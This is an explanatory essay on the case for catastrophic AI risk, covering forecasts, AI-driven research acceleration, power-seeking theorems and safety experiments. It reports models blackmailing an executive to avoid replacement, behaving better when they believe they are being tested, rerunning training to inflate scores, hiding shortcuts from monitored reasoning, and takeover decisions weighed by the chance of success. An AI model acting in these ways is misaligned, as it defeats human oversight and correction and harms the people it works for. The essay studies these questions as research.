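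Models do best on work that a computer can check, partly because developers can train them on it by automatically rewarding success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff found useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

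Results from real workplaces are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

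*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data of this kind to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. The data count against reading "27 hours" as "three days of any office job", but they don't show that progress is slow. OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, from 23% in March.

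Epoch AI has also tested something close to step 2 of the explosion argument, whether a system can find a new way to improve systems like itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access. Their task was to invent a training technique that would match a recent one by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the researchers' paper.

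After an adjustment for how much its technique slowed training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and it seems to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Newer models that had apparently memorised the paper did better but still fell short of the human method, so the models had trouble implementing ideas as well as coming up with them.

The result shows that these two models were not ready to take over AI research, but the standard was demanding, because Epoch AI compared them with researchers who had succeeded. Most human attempts to invent a better training method presumably fail too, and nobody writes papers about the failures. It would be useful to know how a typical researcher would do with the same equipment.

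### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

A system can start the feedback loop by making researchers faster, even if it doesn't replace them. METR spent 11 weeks examining whether this was happening at Anthropic. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast by October 2026 as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's main evidence included test scores for all of Anthropic's models, three of them unreleased. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

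Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence could support more than one interpretation. The assessment therefore gives us an independent group's judgement, which is stronger evidence than a company's claims about itself but much weaker than a published experiment.

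*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. People also usually discover a bottleneck by running into it. *Underdetermination at the frontier* explains that rapid automation can mislead us about bottlenecks because the tasks that companies automate first may be unusually easy to describe and check. If so, automating them quickly only means that companies reach the hard-to-automate tasks sooner.

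Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that readers might draw. One is that AI will soon do all AI research. The other is that progress will then keep accelerating until there is a superintelligence. The report made him much more confident of the first but only moderately more confident of the second, because the second depends on every link in a loop:

- Better AI does more research work. Davidson thinks this link is much stronger than he used to believe.
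- More research work leads to more progress even if computing power stays the same. A twofold speed-up counts against the view that a shortage of computing power stops this from the start, but the shortage could still bite later.
- More research effort continues to produce better AI. He thinks this link is slightly stronger than he had believed.

He concludes that it could still go either way. Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make it two or three times as fast, and he doubts that people could cope with that.

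### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Claude later shortened it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to *AI #196*. Little more than a year earlier, Yudkowsky and Soares had published a book in which a fictional AI, Sable, could solve this problem, an ability that was then still science fiction.

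The proof confirms that methods like today's can produce a mathematician of that standard. It refutes the view that such problems need a kind of insight machines could never have. It also makes the first of Barrett and colleagues' four subclaims, "reachable", somewhat more credible, because a barrier that might have stopped AI well short of superintelligence has not stopped it.

The proof is much weaker evidence for the rest of Sable's story. Someone who expects AI to remain a useful tool could have predicted it as easily as someone who expects AI to kill everyone, so it doesn't favor either view. Mathematics is also unusually suited to machines. An AI system can try an enormous number of approaches and learn immediately which steps are valid, without waiting for an experiment or persuading an official. It would have fewer of these advantages when stealing its own weights or building a laboratory.

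Unlike Sable's makers, Anthropic had outside evaluators studying its unreleased models shortly before the announcement, and governments had begun to discuss the dangers. Kraus was right to expect the world to change before a system like Sable existed.

### What the forecasters are forecasting

Forecasts of powerful AI vary by decades, partly because they are about different things.

| Source | What the forecast is about | Forecast |
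|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median expert) and 2047 (median superforecaster), if it happens this century |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", roughly a machine that can do the mental tasks people typically can | More than 50% likely before 2028, with a provisional estimate of 65% |

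Legg's machine would match ordinary people, while the institute's would have to beat excellent lawyers, accountants and translators at their jobs. A person could consistently expect the first in 2027 and the second twenty years later, although anyone who believes that AI improves itself quickly would expect a shorter gap.

The institute's dates are also conditional, because its panel assumed that the milestone would arrive this century. Someone who gives that a 70% chance, and whose median date is 2050 if it does, gives only about a 35% chance that the milestone will arrive by 2050.

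In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd checked forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most and AI experts less so, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

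This is a reason to move the institute's dates earlier, since its panel answered in April and May, before some of the year's most surprising results. It's less clear how much earlier they should be. Todd scored predictions about things like test results and company revenue over a year or two, and people who underestimate next year's test scores may still overestimate how soon AI will do every office job. The company leaders who predicted well may also have been partly lucky, because people who always predict rapid progress will be right whenever it happens.

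None of these forecasts is about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but Müller and Bostrom did ask about it in 2012 and 2013. Their median respondent gave a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. Few respondents can have imagined the systems of 2026, so their answers are weak evidence now. Given the evidence since then, someone may well build a superintelligence in the coming decades, but this is not certain, because nobody knows whether present trends will continue or whether governments will let them.

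### How much of the agent this evidence supports

Most of this evidence is about capability, and it is uneven. AI is superhuman at some mathematics but below an employee's standard at some ordinary office work. Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to be far better than people at nearly everything.

There is also some evidence of agency, since a model that finishes a 27-hour programming task has to plan, notice mistakes and keep working towards a result. But it does so because someone gave it the task. An argument for catastrophic AI risk usually needs an agent with aims that last beyond the task, and a time horizon does not measure whether a model has such aims.

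There is little evidence about conflicting goals. In Epoch AI's experiment, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance made their results look better. Owen and Bye quote Fable 5 describing its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). The models behaved as if they wanted a good score more than an honest result. That conflicts with what the people who set the task wanted, but it is very different from having a goal that would be easier to achieve if people were dead.

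Decisive power has the least support. In the original argument, it followed from the explosion, because nobody could stop a system that left every rival behind within days. Thorstad points out that if progress is slower, rival projects have time to compete and people have time to react. At OpenAI, people still decide what to study and which results to trust, but they are coming to depend on their agents. When the company asked researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30%.

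## What supports the step from such an agent to catastrophe?

A machine could prove the Riemann hypothesis or finish a 27-hour programming task without ever doing anything its owners would regret. The conditional premise, that catastrophe follows or is likely if someone builds a superintelligent agent, therefore needs its own support. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divide the usual case for it into four questions: why AI systems would seek power, how they would get it, why that would be catastrophic for people, and why anyone would build and use such systems.

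Much recent research is about why AI systems would seek power. Some researchers reason about ideal agents, which always choose whatever best serves their goals. Others put existing models in difficult situations and record how the models behave.

### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers were very careful. It would resist attempts to turn it off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for people's safety. Nobody would have to program it to do this. A robot that cares only about winning has a reason to protect itself, because it can't win games after someone turns it off, and a reason to gather computers, because extra computing power helps it look more moves ahead.

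Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He predicts that designers will have to act to prevent this behavior, not that every advanced AI will show it.

Bostrom later gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental goals, such as surviving, keeping their final goals unchanged and acquiring resources.

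Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that this conflates the claim that money or power would be useful to most agents if they had it with the claim that most agents will therefore try to get it. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk.

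Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If anything that raises the chance of achieving a goal even slightly promotes it, then power promotes almost every goal, but often by too little to make power worth seeking.

### Two buttons

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) used a standard mathematical model from reinforcement learning to find out how many goals would favour seeking power. The model has a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

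A toy case shows the main idea. An agent has two buttons. "Stop" switches it off, which is a single final state. "Continue" lets it choose any one of *k* other final states. The agent stays in its final state for ever, so it wants the one with the highest reward. Suppose we know nothing about the rewards except that they are independent and identically distributed, which means that each is a separate random draw from the same range of values, with the same odds. If ties are impossible:

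1. There are *k* + 1 final states, and exactly one of them has the highest reward.
2. Nothing distinguishes the draws, so each state has the same chance of being the best, 1/(*k* + 1).
3. "Continue" leads to *k* of these states.
4. So the best state lies behind "Continue" with probability *k*/(*k* + 1).

If "Continue" leads to one state, the agent is equally likely to press either button. If it leads to 9 states, the agent continues with probability 90%, and if it leads to 99, with probability 99%. The agent avoids the off state even if it has no fear of death, because "Continue" leads to most of the states it might prefer.

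Turner and colleagues proved a theorem that does not require random draws. They took any set of rewards and considered every way of rearranging them among the states. Suppose the rewards are 5, 2 and 1, and "Continue" leads to two states. Of the six ways to assign the rewards, two give the 5 to the off state and four give it to a state behind "Continue". Turner and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, if the options behind one action include a copy of the options behind another, at least half of the rearrangements that favour one of the two actions favour the one with more options.

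A version of this result applies to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player. If a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game ends in a single final state, whereas staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will therefore avoid the ghosts under most reward functions, including some unrelated to the game's usual score.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which they measure by averaging how well an agent could do under many reward functions. Seeking power in this sense is not always the best policy. In one small environment with random rewards, the action that leads to more power is the best one only a third of the time.

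Their theorems cover optimal agents in finite environments that the agents can fully observe, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and most real tasks involve some hidden information. They write that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that a superintelligent AI would seek power, and they only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### What training does to the result

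Designers don't choose an AI system's rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and the toy case shows how much this could matter. Suppose each reward starts as a random number between 0 and 1, and training then changes some of them. The table shows the probability that the agent presses "Continue".

| States behind "Continue" | No training | Stopping is always worth 0.9 | Every other state loses 0.5 | Every other state loses 1 |
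|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 9 | 90% | 61% | 40% | 0% |
| 99 | 99% | Over 99.9% | 49% | 0% |

If training makes stopping worth 0.9 and leaves the rewards of the k other states random, the agent continues whenever at least one of those rewards is above 0.9. This happens with probability 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is 10% for one state and almost 100% for 99. Penalizing every state behind "Continue" is more reliable. A penalty of 0.5 keeps the probability of continuing at or below one half, however many states there are, and a penalty of 1 makes the agent always stop.

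An AI system that had learned to dislike a few specific ways of defying people would be like the agent with a high reward for stopping, since it could still find an alternative that its training hadn't covered. A system that had learned a general aversion to overriding people would be like the agent with the shared penalty. The theorem doesn't show which of these systems training would produce.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes a similar point about people. Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He could help her, or rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of the values he puts on these outcomes would favour a crime, but it doesn't follow that he was lucky to become someone who would help. People don't acquire their values by random rearrangement, and neither does an AI system that can learn, even imperfectly,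 what people value.

His other example replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements favour entering it. Anyone who trusts this kind of counting should conclude that we could make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. Thorstad thinks a sophisticated agent would more likely notice that Dreamland's states are all much the same and value them similarly. If so, we can't infer much from the number of states about whether the agent would enter Dreamland or avoid being switched off.

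Both examples are good objections to using the theorem to predict what a trained agent will do. A defender can use it for a weaker prediction, about what an agent will tend to do if training leaves part of its goals to chance. In the toy case, the agent whose training raised only the reward for stopping was harmless when it had few options and almost certain to continue when it had many. A superintelligence would presumably have many options. But the defender must also show that training will leave enough to chance. Bales and colleagues similarly advise both sides to pay more attention to the goals that future systems are likely to have.

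### Wanting some power and wanting all of it

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, which he names Sia, has random desires, and asks what we could predict about its choices. In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more acts or later choices, he finds that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its present desires and acts that allow more choices later.

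The bias towards more choices resembles the two-button result, but it is not the same as a desire to survive. Suppose Sia can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Most of Sia's possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires that picks a plan and sticks to it will probably play.

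Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". If someone asks him for a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either. Similarly, Sia could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, but still very unlikely to exterminate humanity.

Even an agent that wants power may not want enough of it to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad would like more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A defender of the conditional premise has to show that many intelligent agents would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad calls this claim "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit". Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to this kind of objection.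 They note that states seek power without destroying every rival, perhaps because they care somewhat about people in other countries.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) replies to Gallow and to earlier work by Thorstad. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it could bring about and with what probabilities. If one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first also widens the agent's range of outcomes in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

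Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power always predicts which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. An agent that would be happy with almost any outcome mainly wants the power to prevent a few terrible ones, while an agent that would be happy with almost none mainly wants the power to bring about its few favourites. The two may therefore choose differently even though both seek power.

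This difficulty mostly disappears when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can satisfy almost any goal. Tarsney therefore thinks we can predict more from instrumental convergence about an agent that could take over the world than about one with many strong rivals.

Suppose an agent values leaving people in charge at 0.6, taking over at 1, and trying and failing at 0. It will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60%. If it values leaving people in charge at 0.95, it needs a chance above 95%. Whether the agent would seek power therefore depends partly on whether it could get it. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that capability need not bring power has less reason to expect a takeover attempt, as well as less reason to expect one to succeed.

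One agent's power does not always come at another's expense. In Tarsney's example, some friends ordering a pizza are all so meek that they would go along with anyone's suggestion, so each of them has absolute power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, one agent's gain in power is at least partly another's loss. Tarsney doesn't assume that real AI systems will have random goals, and he leaves open the possibility that their values will make them uninterested in power. He says that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

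Gallow considers the preservation of desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, and Häggström's paperclip machine relies on it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational when it neglects the means to a goal it has, and an agent that has given up a goal no longer has it. This shows that an agent could lose interest in paperclips without being instrumentally irrational. The argument is less convincing for an agent that sees the change coming, because that agent still has the goal and could protect it.

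### How training can go wrong

Bales and colleagues describe two ways in which training could produce goals that nobody intended. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. Researchers rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and instead of trying to win the race, it steered in circles and collected points indefinitely. Second, a system may learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. A system that had learned to gather apples and avoid monsters also collected shields, which protected it from the monsters. When researchers put it in a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields even though they were no longer useful.

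Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same problem on a larger scale. As Kraus explains, they argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and that training a system to succeed amounts to training it to want things. They compare training to evolution, which favoured people who survived and reproduced but left them craving ice cream and Doritos. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI trained to be helpful could likewise end up with strange goals that happened to go along with helpfulness during training. Kraus objects that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, test the results and make changes.

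Thorstad accepts that such mistakes happen but thinks the known examples are too small, and the systems involved too simple, to support fears of catastrophe. A system that slightly overvalued green tea would have a goal nobody intended, but this would matter little. A catastrophe requires a system that gives far too little weight to keeping people in control, or so much weight to something else that it would sacrifice people's control to get more of it.

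He also thinks that language models understand people too well to make the cruder mistakes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that tries to cure cancer as quickly as possible by giving everyone tumours to experiment on. Thorstad put this to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused, saying its aim would be to save lives and prevent suffering.

This is good evidence that the model understood what people want, but weaker evidence of what it would do, since someone can understand why embezzlement is wrong and still embezzle. To learn how a model acts, researchers have to give it a task and an incentive to do it badly.

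### The blackmail experiments

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt defended using both thought experiments and tests in a series of essays in 2022. He argued that the behaviour of current systems is an incomplete guide to later ones, because AI models can develop new abilities as they grow. In *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor*, he recommended also considering how people behave and how an imagined ideal agent would. He thought that many engineers gave thought experiments too little weight, but he also criticized people who relied on them alone. In another essay, he argued that findings about existing systems often hold surprisingly well for later ones.

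Omohundro predicted that machines would resist being turned off, and researchers can now look for something like this. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several companies. Each model managed email for a fictional business and had a harmless goal, such as promoting American competitiveness. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. Nobody told the model to act on either fact.

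Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. In 100 trials each, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not stop it. In a control experiment where nobody threatened the model and its successor would share its goal, the researchers saw only one attempt at blackmail.

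These models are now old, and Anthropic said at the time that it had not seen such behaviour in real use. The scenario was also artificial, because the researchers designed it to leave the models few other ways to protect their goals. But the experiment counts against the idea that a model with a harmless goal and ordinary safety training would never deliberately harm someone to keep working.

It is harder to say why the models did it. When Claude Opus 4 had to say whether the situation was real or a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of trials where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of trials where it said it was a test. The model may have behaved better because it thought researchers were watching, in which case good results in other tests would be less reassuring. But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so something else about those trials might explain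 both the belief and the behaviour.

### Training on reasons

Anthropic's later work suggests that training can greatly reduce such behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues experimented on older Claude models. Training one model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that put it in fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is very different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

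When they instead trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its score on the test improved, but its results on separate audits did not. In terms of the toy case, practice on particular cases seems to have worked like a higher reward for one state, and training on reasons more like a penalty on many states at once. The result counts against the conditional premise, because it suggests that developers can teach lessons that apply beyond the cases they thought of. It doesn't show that the lessons would still hold in a far more capable system, or in one with a real chance of taking power.

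Researchers also can't tell from a good score whether a model would try to protect its goals from later training. If they saw a model do so, they would have some support for Bostrom's prediction, but they would still need to know what the goals were, because the model might be protecting goals that its developers wanted it to have. If the goals were bad, this behaviour would make them very difficult to correct.

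Researchers can look for a model's goals in the reasoning it writes down as it works, but training could accidentally make this evidence unreliable. Suppose that developers penalise a model for taking shortcuts, and that the penalty also falls on any reasoning that mentions one. Before the training, the model takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 90 of them; afterwards, it takes 80 and mentions 20. Shortcuts have fallen by a fifth, but someone who read only the reasoning would think they had fallen by more than three-quarters, because the number left unmentioned has risen from 10 to 60. Similarly, a model might seek power without ever writing about it.

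### The lesson of the chimpanzees

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee named Washoe once saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", and some researchers thought she had invented a name for it, but she may have been signing about the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and concluded that Nim was mostly copying his teachers.

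Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in studies of scheming. They say that researchers rely too much on striking anecdotes, often use no proper controls, describe models in terms suited to human minds, and lack a clear theory of what scheming is. Language models are trained on many stories in which a threatened machine turns on its makers. A model placed in such a story may continue the plot without having any lasting desire to survive.

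Lynch and colleagues answer part of this criticism, since they counted behaviour over many trials and included a control. But the control removed much of the story's drama along with the threat. In a better control, the executive might plan to replace another company's software, in which the model had no stake. If the model blackmailed him just as often, the drama would explain its behaviour better than a desire to keep working would. If it stopped, the evidence for self-preservation would be stronger.

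Whether a model blackmails people to complete a story or to pursue a lasting goal matters less to someone deciding whether to let it manage their email, because the blackmail happens either way. The distinction matters more to the conditional premise, because a tendency to act out stories might disappear with different training or instructions, while a lasting goal could shape what a system does across many tasks.

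The criticism also applies to reassuring results, because a model that behaves well in an artificial test may be playing the part of a trustworthy machine. A test that seems to show a model is safe therefore needs good controls as much as Anthropic's blackmail tests do. Researchers could check, for example, that the model noticed the opportunity to misbehave and could have taken it. Otherwise, its good behaviour is very little evidence of its goals.

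### Whether safe tests can be informative

Yudkowsky and Soares object instead that a system weak enough to test safely is a poor guide to one that could kill everyone. Kraus suggests they may be assuming a sudden jump in intelligence, like the one that took humans far beyond chimpanzees.

An argument for catastrophe may not need to assume a sudden jump in the agent's abilities. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the agent, a failed one 0, and leaving people in charge 0.6. The agent would not attempt a takeover with a 5% chance of success, but it would attempt one with a 70% chance. Its goals would be the same throughout, and its abilities might have grown quite smoothly, so years of good behaviour would show only that its chance of success had not yet been high enough.

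This is a strong reason not to treat good behaviour as proof of good goals, but it also makes bad behaviour less informative. If weak systems are a poor guide to superintelligence, the blackmail experiments aren't strong evidence that a superintelligence would be hostile. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a failure at least shows developers don't yet know how to train even a weak system reliably. That is fair, but then success at training weak systems, such as Kutasov and colleagues reported, should also be some evidence of developers' ability to train AI.

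Kraus hopes that AI systems could help researchers solve the problem before anyone builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such systems might help people understand what goes on inside a model, but reply that people could find a problem there and still not know how to fix it. They also claim that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. That seems too strong, because people can often check a solution they couldn't have found, for example by using a computer to check a mathematical proof. Goals are harder to check than proofs, though, because there is no agreed formal statement of what a safe goal is.

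### What would change people's minds

A sceptic like Thorstad should worry more if models from several developers pursued the same unwanted goal across unrelated tasks in well-controlled experiments, and more still if the goal survived training on reasons and grew stronger in more capable models. That pattern would be hard to explain as role-playing or as a quirk of one company's methods. So far there is no such pattern, although the blackmail results did come from several developers' models.

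Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares should become less worried if the same training kept working on successive generations of models, including in situations unlike any in the training. They should give more weight to tests in which a model had good reason to think it could succeed at something harmful, because these are closer to the case they fear. If they say that no result from a system weaker than a superintelligence could reassure them, nobody can safely produce evidence against their view.

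How much a passed safety test should reassure people depends on how often a dangerous model would also pass. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has dangerous goals, and that a safe model would pass 99% of the time. If a dangerous model would also pass 99% of the time, a pass leaves the chance at 30%. If a dangerous model would pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 26%, and if it would pass only 10% of the time, to about 4%. Researchers can estimate how often dangerous models pass by deliberately giving some models harmful goals and having testers try to identify them without being told which they are. The estimate would be least reliable for a superintelligence, but people could use it to judge how much to trust a pass from the models that come before one.
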